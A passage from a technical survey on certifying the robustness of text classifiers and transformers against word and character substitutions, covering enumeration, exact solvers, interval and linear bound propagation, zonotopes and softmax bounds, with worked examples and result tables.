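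Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, combined attack and enumeration in one tool. It first runs the model on every text with one word replaced. If a text fails, the distance is 1 and the job is done. Otherwise, the tool uses the scores it has just collected to build an attack. It applies the most damaging replacements one after another until the label changes, then puts back the original words that matter least, as long as the label stays wrong. After that it checks every pair of replacements, then every triple. A user can stop it at any time and still have two valid bounds. For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the bracket after the first round was 2 ≤ d ≤ 9. In the third round, the tool found a failure three substitutions away, so d = 3. (Sun and Ruan plot the first lower bound as 1 because they report the certified radius.)

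Sun and Ruan's bounds on BERT met by the second round for more than 850 of about 900 texts. In this procedure, the bounds meet when the enumeration reaches a failure, so BERT failed within two substitutions on roughly 95% of these texts. This also means that a narrow bracket is easiest to get when the model is fragile. In Yang and colleagues' test, BERT failed within two substitutions on 26% of IMDB reviews and 40% of short ones. The two results don't directly conflict, because Sun and Ruan used counter-fitted embeddings to choose synonyms and limited the length of the texts.

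### Character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of which bound is loose, because they ran an attack, a fast proof and a full enumeration on the same texts. Their classifiers take single characters as input and have one convolutional layer. They measure Levenshtein distance in characters.

The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a number G such that one edit can reduce the correct label's lead over any rival by at most G. If the lead is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits cannot overturn it, so the certified radius is 2 and the lower bound L is 3. Computing the radius takes a single run of the model. The upper bound comes from an attack called Charmer.

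| Texts | Edits allowed | Attack finds no failure | Enumeration finds no failure | Proof rules out failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles in four topics | 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| News articles in four topics | 2 | 46.47% | ran out of time | 13.93% |
| Short film reviews | 1 | 48.81% | 48.78% | 14.57% |
| Short film reviews | 2 | 30.70% | ran out of time | 0.73% |
| Articles from a fake-news dataset | 2 | 79.33% | ran out of time | 75.33% |

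With one edit, Charmer missed a failure on about one news article in a thousand. Nearly all of the 23-point gap between attack and proof therefore comes from the proof failing to certify articles that no single edit breaks. Checking every variant took 29 seconds per article, which is practical, but a news article can have up to 85,686 variants with one edit and vastly more with two. Nobody knows how much of the two-edit gap is due to the attack. On the fake-news articles, the gap is only four points. They are much longer, so one character probably matters less, but the result rests on just 50 articles.

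The proof works only because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the classifiers to keep G at 1 or below, which lowers their accuracy a lot. Without this constraint, their film-review classifier labelled 86–89% of unedited reviews correctly, but the proof certified none of them. With the constraint, accuracy on the same reviews fell to 63–67%, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7%.

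### Failures that are close but rare

Changing four or five words is usually enough to make BERT misclassify a text, so Yang and colleagues asked why it still works well in practice. They estimated how common failures are by drawing 5,000 random variants of each of 1,000 texts, with up to 25% of the words replaced from the same synonym lists, and recording how often BERT still classified the variants correctly.

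The number 5,000 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random draws is likely to stray from the true value. To be within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

variants. With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, this gives 4,794.

On 90.66% of IMDB texts, BERT classified more than 90% of the random variants correctly. The attack had broken 89.9% of texts, so most reviews must have a failure a few words away even though more than 90% of random synonym combinations are harmless.

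BERT's prediction usually stays the same after about 50 random substitutions, but four or five well-chosen ones usually change it. The random variants are further from the original than the attack's texts because far more of the permitted variants have 50 words replaced than five. If every word in a 215-word review has five alternatives, over 90% of the permitted variants use the maximum of 53 substitutions.

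Yang and colleagues interpret the failing texts as ordinary generalisation errors, plausible texts that the model happens to get wrong, and they compare a user's choice among synonyms to rolling a die. The comparison fits careless variation in wording, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Sampling also can't replace the lower bound. Even if all 5,000 sampled variants of a review pass, the guarantee still allows up to 2.5% of all its variants to fail. That could be an enormous number of texts, and one of them could differ from the review by a single word.

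### Any token in any position

Enumeration gives useful lower bounds only with short lists of replacements. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 2.56 million texts at distance 1 and about 3.1 × 10¹² at distance 2. At 10,000 model runs per second, checking every text takes a little over four minutes at distance 1, about ten years at distance 2, and more than seven million years at distance 3. A laboratory could establish L = 2 for a short prompt by brute force, but going much further requires a proof that covers many texts at once.

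### Solving for the exact distance

One such approach is to write the whole network as equations and inequalities and have an optimisation program find the nearest failing input. If the program finishes, both bounds equal d(x). *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) did this for small transformers.

Their program minimises the distance between the original input and a changed input that the network mislabels. Each value inside the network becomes a variable. Multiplying by fixed weights gives linear constraints. Each unit that turns negative values into zero gets a yes-or-no variable that records which of its two states it is in. The attention layers, which set how much each token draws on the others, also multiply variables by other variables, so the program needs quadratic constraints too.

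Liao and colleagues had to change two parts of the standard transformer to make this work. Attention normally turns raw scores into weights with softmax, whose exponentials these constraints can't express exactly. They replaced it with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.4 and −1, the threshold is 0.2 and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The threshold depends on which scores are largest, so the program also needs yes-or-no variables that sort them. They also changed layer normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, by keeping the subtraction of the mean but dropping the division by the spread of the values. The answers are therefore exact for the modified network but are not bounds for a standard transformer.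 Neither change reduced accuracy much on their task.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) showed how to compute the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score lies in a known interval. This makes the bound exact for the softmax step, but not for the whole network.

The networks that Liao and colleagues solved were tiny, with about 1,600 units, and used driving data rather than text. They predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane from ten time steps of 14 measurements, such as speed and distance to the lane centre. In the timing tests, the transformer had one layer and only the last time step could change, but the program still had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables. Without special measures, solving it took an average of 39 minutes per input on five inputs and sometimes hit the one-hour limit.

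Two techniques cut the average time to under four minutes. The first computes tighter ranges for the sparsemax outputs in advance, which fixes some of the variables. The second searches outwards in rings, starting with the smallest changes. If time runs out, the rings already searched contain no failures, so the inner edge of the current ring is a valid lower bound.

Liao and colleagues used the solver to compare architectures without the risk that one would look more robust only because it had faced a weaker attack. The transformer was more accurate than a similar-sized network without attention, at 98.3% against 97.5%. But of 60 inputs, the transformer had the larger distance to failure on 26 and the other network on 32, with two ties. A second test used five networks of each kind and 100 inputs per kind. Within a small fixed distance, the networks without attention had no failures on any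 of their 100 inputs, while the transformers had no failures on 69 of theirs.

Applying this method to text would add a difficulty because tokens are discrete. The most direct encoding uses one yes-or-no variable for each possible token at each position. For 20 positions and 128,000 possible tokens, that is 2.56 million variables, not including any needed to encode the network. That count is about a thousand times the number of variables in Liao and colleagues' whole problem.

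## How are bounds carried through attention?

Exact solvers are too slow for all but tiny networks. Bound propagation, which La Malfa and colleagues used for their lower bounds, instead computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. If the correct label doesn't score highest for all values in the final ranges, the check is inconclusive, because the ranges may include values the network can't produce. In a transformer, much of this extra width comes from attention.

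### A box around the synonyms

Interval bound propagation, the simplest form, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each number. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used it against an attacker who may replace every word of a text at once, choosing each replacement from that word's list of up to eight near neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings. For each position, they take the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate over the original word and its replacements, which gives a box containing all the allowed embeddings.

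Suppose "great" has the embedding (3, 1), "good" has (2, 2) and "fine" has (1, 1). The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate, x, and from 1 to 2 in the second, y. A small network computes p = x + y and q = x − y, replaces negative results with zero (ReLU), and outputs the score p − q − 1. A score above zero means "positive".

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Its output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the bottom, and lowest when these are reversed. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of an input range gives the two ends of the output range.

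| Quantity | great | good | fine | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| p = x + y | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| q = x − y | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 to 2 |
| p after ReLU | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| q after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| score | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 to 4 |

All three words get a positive score, but the interval reaches down to −1, so the check fails. A score of −1 would need both p = 2 and q = 2, but the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x = 3. The intervals don't record that p and q depend on the same x.

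This loss makes intervals nearly useless for networks trained in the usual way. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep their intervals narrow, by minimizing the ordinary training loss plus the largest loss that the intervals allow. The table shows the share of texts that a network classifies correctly under a genetic attack and the share that the intervals certify. The true share of robust texts lies between the two.

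| Network and task | Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB reviews | normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, IMDB reviews | with intervals | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Attention-based, sentence pairs | normal | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Attention-based, sentence pairs | with random synonyms added | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Attention-based, sentence pairs | with intervals | 73.7% | 72.4% |

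A certificate here covers every combination of synonyms, so within these lists the distance to failure is infinite for 74.2% of the reviews. The median review has about 10³¹ variants, too many to enumerate. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

In exchange, accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The narrow gap also depends on the training method. Adding random synonyms to the training data made the attention-based network almost as hard to attack as training with intervals did, but almost none of its answers could be certified with intervals. That network, which compares the words of two sentences through attention, is also much simpler than a transformer.

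A box is a poor fit when the attacker may change only a few words, because it includes texts in which every word has changed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) replaces the box at the input with a simplex, the multi-dimensional version of a triangle. One corner is the original text. Each possible single substitution adds another corner, at δ times the displacement it causes, where δ is the number of substitutions allowed. Suppose a text has ten positions, the substitution at each raises one input by 1, and the first layer sums the inputs. With δ = 2, the simplex gives a maximum increase of 2, which is correct, while the box gives 10. Huang and colleagues compute the first layer's ranges from the corners of the simplex and use ordinary intervals after that.

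Intervals fail on deep networks even with a better input region. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied them to BERT, but the intervals gave no usable result because their width grows exponentially with depth.

### Remembering where a value came from

Linear relaxation keeps some information that intervals lose. For each value, it stores two linear functions of the input rather than two numbers. One function never exceeds the value, and the other never falls below it.

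In the small network, p is always positive, so ReLU leaves it as x + y. The range of q is −1 to 2, and over that range a straight line from 0 at q = −1 to 2 at q = 2 never falls below ReLU. The line is ⅔(q + 1), or ⅔(x − y + 1). Subtracting it from p gives a lower bound on the score:

score ≥ (x + y) − ⅔(x − y + 1) − 1 = ⅓x + 5⁄3·y − 5⁄3.

The smallest value of this expression in the box is ⅓, at x = 1 and y = 1. The score is therefore always positive, so the check that failed with intervals now succeeds. The bound is still below the true minimum of 1 because the straight line lies above ReLU for most values of q.

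### Why attention is harder

In an attention layer, each position i computes three vectors from its current embedding: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer's output at position i is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √c,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₜ exp(sᵢₜ),

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where c is the number of coordinates in a query. The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant position j is to position i. Softmax, the middle step, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the last step averages the values with those weights.

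Attention multiplies two uncertain quantities when it compares queries with keys and again when it weights the values. Each output also depends on every position, so changing one word makes all the outputs uncertain, and a verifier has to track these dependencies.

Intervals can pass through all three steps of attention. Jia and colleagues bound a product by multiplying the ends of the two ranges in all four combinations and taking the smallest and largest results. A softmax weight is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. But intervals again discard how each result depends on the input.

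### Two planes around a product

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to carry linear bounds through attention, in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. The central step is to enclose the product z = xy between two planes, given that x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y].

Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives the lower plane:

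xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

In the same way, (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives the upper plane:

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane leaves less volume between itself and the curved surface z = xy. The opposite corners of the range give a second pair of planes that leave the same volume, and Shi and colleagues simply use the first pair.

The planes help because later layers can cancel terms. Suppose x and y both lie between 1 and 2, and a later layer computes xy − x. With intervals, xy lies between 1 and 4, so the bounds on xy − x are −1 and 3. The lower plane for xy is x + y − 1, so xy − x is at least y − 1, which is at least 0. The upper plane is 2x + y − 2, so xy − x is at most x + y − 2, which is at most 2. The planes therefore give a range of 0 to 2, which is the true range.

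Such exact results are unusual. If x and y can be positive or negative, the planes are far from the product even in the middle of the range:

| Range of x and y | Lower plane | Upper plane | Bounds at (0, 0) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −x − y − 1 | x − y + 1 | −1 and 1 | 2 |
| −½ to ½ | −½x − ½y − ¼ | ½x − ½y + ¼ | −¼ and ¼ | ½ |

The product at (0, 0) is 0 in both rows. Halving the ranges shrinks the gap fourfold because the gap at any point is (u_y − l_y)(x − l_x), which scales with the width of both ranges. Likewise, in deeper networks, if one attention layer doubles the width of the ranges that enter the next, the error in each product there becomes four times as large.

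### Softmax and the weighted sum

Shi and colleagues split softmax into simpler steps. The exponential curves upwards, so a straight line between its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. They normally take the tangent at the middle of the range. But the sum of the exponentials is in a denominator, and a lower bound of zero would allow an infinitely large weight, so they move the tangent point far enough left to keep the lower bound positive.

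This can make the bound much looser. For a score between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint falls to about −7.4 at a score of 0, so it is unusable. The tangent at 0.99 stays positive, but at a score of 4 it is only about 10.8, while the exponential is 54.6.

The next step bounds the reciprocal of the sum, again with a line between the end points and a tangent. Multiplying each exponential by this reciprocal gives the attention weight, and multiplying the weights by the values gives the output. Both multiplications use the planes for xy, which brings the total to three uses per attention layer.

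### Forward, backward and the search for ε

A verifier can build linear bounds in two directions. A forward pass keeps a lower and an upper bound on each value, both linear functions of the input, and updates them at every layer. A backward pass starts from the value being bounded, writes its bounds in terms of the previous layer, and keeps substituting until only the input remains. The backward pass is usually tighter because positive and negative weights can cancel during the substitution, while in the forward pass the differences between upper and lower slopes add up regardless of the weights' signs.

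A full backward pass needs on the order of m²n² matrices for m steps in the network and n positions, because attention makes every position depend on every other. Shi and colleagues carry bounds forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest, which reduces the number to about m²n. On small one-word tests with Yelp reviews, this mixed method verified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for a full backward pass and 0.599 in 12 seconds for a full forward pass.

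The finished calculation gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over its rival, of the form w·x + b, where x is the embedding that may change. If x may move up to a straight-line distance ε from its original value x₀, the lowest possible lead is

w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. A positive result is a proof for that ε. However, w and b themselves depend on ε, because a larger region widens the ranges inside the network and changes all the lines and planes, so the verifier can't just solve for the largest ε that works.

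Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use binary search. They start at ε = 0.01 and double it until the check fails. If 0.16 passes and 0.32 fails, they test 0.24 next, and they keep halving the interval for a fixed number of rounds. The largest ε that passes is the verified bound L(x). It remains valid even if the search stops early, since each passed check is a complete proof.

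A bound of this kind is a distance between embeddings, and converting it into a number of token edits takes further work. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that the bound also covers only substitutions.

### How much of the distance the proof covers

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers on Yelp reviews and on sentences from film reviews, and allowed one word's embedding to change. For the upper bound, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. The table gives averages over ten texts of at most 32 words and over the positions in each text.

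| Texts | Layers | Nearest failing word | Verified ε | Verified share | ε from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Film reviews | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Film reviews | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

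With one layer, linear bounds are over a thousand times larger than interval bounds, and with three layers they are about 100 million times larger. Each extra layer divides the interval bound by at least 300.

Enumeration finds the nearest failing word at each position, so the upper bound cannot be tighter here and the whole gap comes from the lower bound. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the proof also covers vectors that belong to no word. But on Yelp the verified ε is almost seven times smaller with three layers than with one, while the nearest failing word is about as far away. This is probably because the relaxations become looser with depth, although failures at vectors that belong to no word may also be closer in the three-layer model.

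The share also depends on how the embedding's movement is measured. If ε limits the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates (the ℓ1 distance), the proof for the three-layer Yelp network covers only 2% of the distance to the nearest failing word.

All of these networks use the same simplified layer normalisation as Liao and colleagues' networks, which omits the division by the spread of the values. With the standard version, the one-layer Yelp network's verified ε was 0.019 and the nearest failing word was at 15.4, so the proof covered about 0.1% of the distance. The spread is calculated from squared differences from the mean. When a difference could be either positive or negative, the best linear lower bound on its square is zero. If this happens for many coordinates, the verifier's lower bound on the spread is close to zero, and dividing by the spread gives an enormous range of possible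 values. The simplified networks were about as accurate as the standard ones.

Even loose bounds seem to reflect how much each word matters. Shi and colleagues ranked the words in 100 film-review sentences by how far each could move in a one-layer transformer before the proof failed. They compared the ranking with human sentiment labels, scored from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or negative. The words with the least room to move averaged 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients. The words with the most room averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for those with the smallest gradients.

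### Zonotopes

Another way to track shared causes is to write every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. In the small network from earlier, x = 2 + e₁ and y = 1.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Before ReLU, p is 3.5 + e₁ + 0.5e₂ and q is 0.5 + e₁ − 0.5e₂. Subtracting them gives p − q = 3 + e₂, which lies between 2 and 4, whereas subtracting the separate intervals for p and q would give 0 to 6. The set of points that such expressions describe is a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a sequence of these expressions with shared unknowns.

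Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative has to be approximated, and so does a product, because a term such as e₁e₂ isn't linear. The error from each approximation goes into a new unknown. The number of unknowns therefore grows as the calculation moves through the network, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that verifiers occasionally remove some to stay fast, which widens the ranges.

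Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that adapts zonotopes to attention, in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. An ordinary zonotope lets each unknown vary independently, so it poorly approximates a ball, the set of all points within a straight-line distance ε of a centre. In 256 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball has corners 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes can limit a group of unknowns jointly, for example by requiring that their squares add up to at most 1. DeepT also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1, which Shi and colleagues' method ignores.

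*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that its method, DeepT, achieves average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. DeepT was also the first method to certify transformers on long texts when an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Like a certificate from Jia and colleagues, this certificate means that no combination of words from the synonym lists makes the model fail. On texts where DeepT had a high success rate, checking the variants one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

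### Bounding softmax in one step

DeepT and the method of Shi and colleagues both bound the exponentials and the reciprocal separately, so the error in the first approximation carries into the second. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead derives curved bounds on the whole softmax function, then replaces each with a single tangent plane. Each plane is still a valid bound because the curved upper bound bends downwards and so lies below its tangent planes, while the curved lower bound bends upwards and lies above them.

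Their best upper bound comes from rewriting the first softmax weight as

a₁ = exp(−log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − s₁)).

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so its negative is concave. The only other step is the outer exponential, and the straight line between its end points bounds it from above.

Take two scores whose difference lies between −2 and 2. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5. Wei and colleagues' formulas give these upper bounds at that point:

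| Method | Upper bound on the weight |
|---|---|
| Linear bound at each step | 0.91 |
| Highest weight anywhere in the range | 0.88 |
| Curved bound from exponentials and reciprocal | 0.79 |
| Curved bound from the logarithm of the sum | 0.67 |

The step-by-step bound is looser here than the highest weight the range allows. Wei and colleagues prove that their two curved upper bounds always rank in the order shown and that both are at least as tight as the step-by-step bound.

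The improvement was much larger for images than for text. On a network with attention that reads handwritten digits, step-by-step bounds certified 11.0% of images against changes of up to six brightness levels out of 256 in every pixel, while the best new bound certified 46.0%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the best new bound raised the certified share from 26.4% to 28.2% when every embedding coordinate could change by up to 0.16, and made no difference when the limit was 0.02. Softmax was therefore probably not the main source of error in the text model, and the products are an obvious candidate.

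### Mixing two planes

Liu and colleagues return to the products, and to the second pair of planes that Shi and colleagues left unused. For x and y between −1 and 1, the two upper planes are x − y + 1 and −x + y + 1. The product never exceeds either plane, so it can't exceed any weighted average of them. This gives a whole family of valid upper bounds:

(1 − α)(x − y + 1) + α(−x + y + 1), with α between 0 and 1.

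Setting α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane, and α = 1 gives the other one. The best choice depends on what the network does with the product afterwards. The table shows the highest value that each choice allows for three expressions a later layer might compute.

| Expression | True maximum | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| xy − x + y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xy + x − y | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

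No fixed α is best for all three, so Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, chooses α separately for each product. They derive the mixture by writing the lower of two planes A and B as A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing ReLU with its linear lower bound α(A − B) then gives exactly the weighted average. Verifiers for simpler networks have long had to choose such slopes for ReLU, so Liu and colleagues could borrow two strategies from those verifiers.

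The fast version, r-BuFFeT, uses a rule to pick one of the two planes for each product. The slower version, o-BuFFeT, computes the lower bound on the correct label's lead, then raises it by adjusting all the α values with gradient descent. Every point in the continuous range it searches gives a valid bound, whereas an attacker's gradient proposes a token that may turn out to be useless. A poor α only makes the bound looser, so the optimiser can stop as soon as the bound is positive. In one example, Shi and colleagues' method could not prove the required lead, but o-BuFFeT did so after about 800 steps.

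Liu and colleagues tested five architectures, each with one version trained on Yelp reviews and another on film reviews. The architectures were transformers with one, two, three and six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. Each of the ten models had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. Each task was to find the largest ε that could be verified when a single word could move by up to ε in ℓ1 distance. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' method.

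With one layer, the results on film reviews were about the same as the baseline's. The advantage over the baseline grew with depth, as expected if errors in the products build up from layer to layer. With six layers, r-BuFFeT verified an ε up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was a factor of about 2.7. o-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline in only one of the 1,400 tasks, because the optimiser failed to find α values as good as setting every α to 0.

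These are the best cases, and typical gains are smaller. In a separate test on the three-layer film-review model, Liu and colleagues fixed ε and measured the proven lead instead. On average, o-BuFFeT raised it by 0.5%, Wei and colleagues' softmax bound by 1.2%, and the two together by 1.6%. The gains add up because the methods work on different parts of attention, but both are small for this model.

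The optimisation is also slow. For the six-layer film-review model, the average time to find the largest ε rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline, while r-BuFFeT took at most 1.7 times as long.

Even a 3.6-fold improvement would leave most of the gap open where Shi and colleagues' bounds are weakest. Their verified radius for the three-layer Yelp network was 2% of the ℓ1 distance to the nearest failing word, and 3.6 times that is about 7%. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues trained different networks and did not measure that distance. They also did not run DeepT on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether BuFFeT verifies larger radii than DeepT's 2021 zonotopes.

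## Why have propagated bounds not reached large language models?

As of late 2026, the largest language transformers verified from input to output appear to be those in Liu and colleagues' tests of BuFFeT. One design has six layers and represents each token with 512 numbers, and another, TinyBERT, has four layers. By comparison, Llama-3-8B, a fairly small chat model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, a pretrained generator with 12 layers, but bounds only single attention heads and parts of single layers.

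Running time is one obstacle. On film reviews, Shi and colleagues' method took an average of 0.06 seconds to find the largest ε for a one-layer model and 11.4 seconds for a six-layer model. More computing power would not be enough, because the bounds get looser with depth, they cover regions that may contain no other token, some operations in real models are very hard to bound, and a generator's output becomes part of its input.

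### Errors grow with depth

In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned a mixture of two planes for each product, as BuFFeT does. The table gives the average ε they verified when one word's embedding could move in any direction.

| Texts | Planes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | fixed | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
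| Yelp | tuned | 0.323 | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Film reviews | fixed | 0.466 | 0.329 | 0.271 |
| Film reviews | tuned | 0.468 | 0.336 | 0.279 |

With tuned planes, the verified ε for three layers is 44% of the one-layer value on Yelp and 60% on film reviews. Tuning raises ε by at most 9%. The decline with depth probably comes mostly from looser bounds rather than from deeper networks failing at smaller distances, because in Shi and colleagues' tests, the nearest failing word was about as far away with three layers as with one.

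Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *GaLileo* (2024), blame errors in softmax that accumulate from layer to layer. They bound softmax as a single function and get certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method.

Ataei proves that better planes can't remove all of the error. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a verifier needs a plane that stays above xy. The product is 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the plane must be at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The product there is 0, so the plane is too high by at least 1. Every mixture of the two planes has this error. A verifier that bounds operations one at a time adds up such errors, even when no single input could make all the operations reach their worst values.

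To measure the effect, Ataei let one token entering a GPT-2 layer move slightly, subtracted the layer's linear response, which bound propagation handles well, and examined the remainder. The theory predicted that bounding each operation separately would overestimate the remainder by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722). At the smallest movements tested, the bounds from CROWN, a standard linear-relaxation method, were 1.26 to 2.34 times as loose as predicted. The factor applies only to the remainder, which is small when the token moves very little. But the remainder grows with the square of the movement, and a proof about the whole model has to carry it through every later layer.

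### Which tokens does a certified ball contain?

A verified ε becomes a statement about text only when we know which tokens it covers. If the original token has embedding e₀ and token t has embedding eₜ, the certified set is

T(ε) = {t : ‖eₜ − e₀‖ ≤ ε}.

Finding this set takes one distance calculation per vocabulary entry. The calculations must use the same distance measure as the proof, and the vectors must come from the point in the network where the proof starts.

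In the invented example from the first section, "hot" has the vector (1, 1), "cold" has (1, 2) and "Tuesday" has (4, 5). The distance from "hot" is 1 to "cold" and 5 to "Tuesday". A certificate with ε = 0.7 covers no replacement, and one with ε = 1.2 covers only "cold". Raising ε from 1.2 to 4.9 would take a much stronger proof but would cover no additional text.

If the model labels a text correctly, L is already 1 in substitution distance. To raise L to 2, the certified set at each position must include every permitted token. An evaluator could run the model on the tokens outside the ball, but at distance 1 they could run it on every permitted token instead. Balls would save more computation when several tokens change at once, because they would cover every combination of tokens from the certified sets, but the verified ε shrinks as more positions change.

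Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words, which limits what their results show about text. A rough calculation suggests that such balls can be almost empty. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.4 times their length apart. Ataei's certificates for GPT-2 cover movements of up to 2% of a token vector's length. Another vector of the same length would be that close only if its cosine similarity with the original were at least 0.9998, which would make it almost a duplicate.

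The opposite approach is to draw a box around the whole vocabulary. In the example, the box runs from 1 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 5 in the second. A proof for this box would cover every substitution at that position, but such a proof is often impossible because some substitutions change the correct label.

Even boxes around synonyms are often too large for interval bounds to certify a prediction. In Jia and colleagues' tests, these bounds certified almost no reviews for a convolutional network trained in the usual way. A box around the whole vocabulary contains every synonym box, so its interval bounds cannot be tighter. La Malfa and colleagues did certify some reviews against every replacement of a word, but they used ten-dimensional embeddings and changed only one word in a long text.

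### Attention can amplify tiny changes

A verifier could skip propagation if it had a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, like the one Abad Rocamora and colleagues use for character edits. For embeddings, this constant limits how much the output can change per unit of distance the embeddings move. In 2021, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite constant when its inputs are unbounded.

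A small example shows why. Take three tokens represented by the numbers 0, t and −t, and let queries, keys and values all equal the tokens themselves. At the first position, all scores are zero, so attention averages the three numbers and outputs 0. Now increase the first token from 0 to a tiny number h. Its scores with the other two become ht and −ht, which shifts attention towards t. The output rises by about

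h(2t² + 1)/3.

This is h for t = 1, 67h for t = 10 and 6,667h for t = 100. Since t can be as large as we like, no constant works for all inputs.

Real models usually normalise tokens before attention, which keeps their values bounded, but GPT-2 is still very sensitive. When Ataei let every token move by 1% of its length, the upper bound on some token's attention weight was typically about 14 times the lower bound. At 2%, it was about 190 times the lower bound.

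Ataei traces the difficulty to the multiplication of queries and keys. Softmax itself is easy to bound, because the total change in its weights is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest change in the scores. With a fixed query, an algorithm can find an attention head's exact worst case over boxes and balls in polynomial time. If the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard for boxes, even with two tokens.

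The next table shows how far three methods overestimate the output range of one GPT-2 head, as a multiple of the true range. The numbers are medians over all 144 heads and five prompts. Ataei estimated the true range by searching for extreme inputs.

| Movement of each token | Intervals | Linear relaxation (CROWN) | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of its length | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.019 |
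| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.098 |

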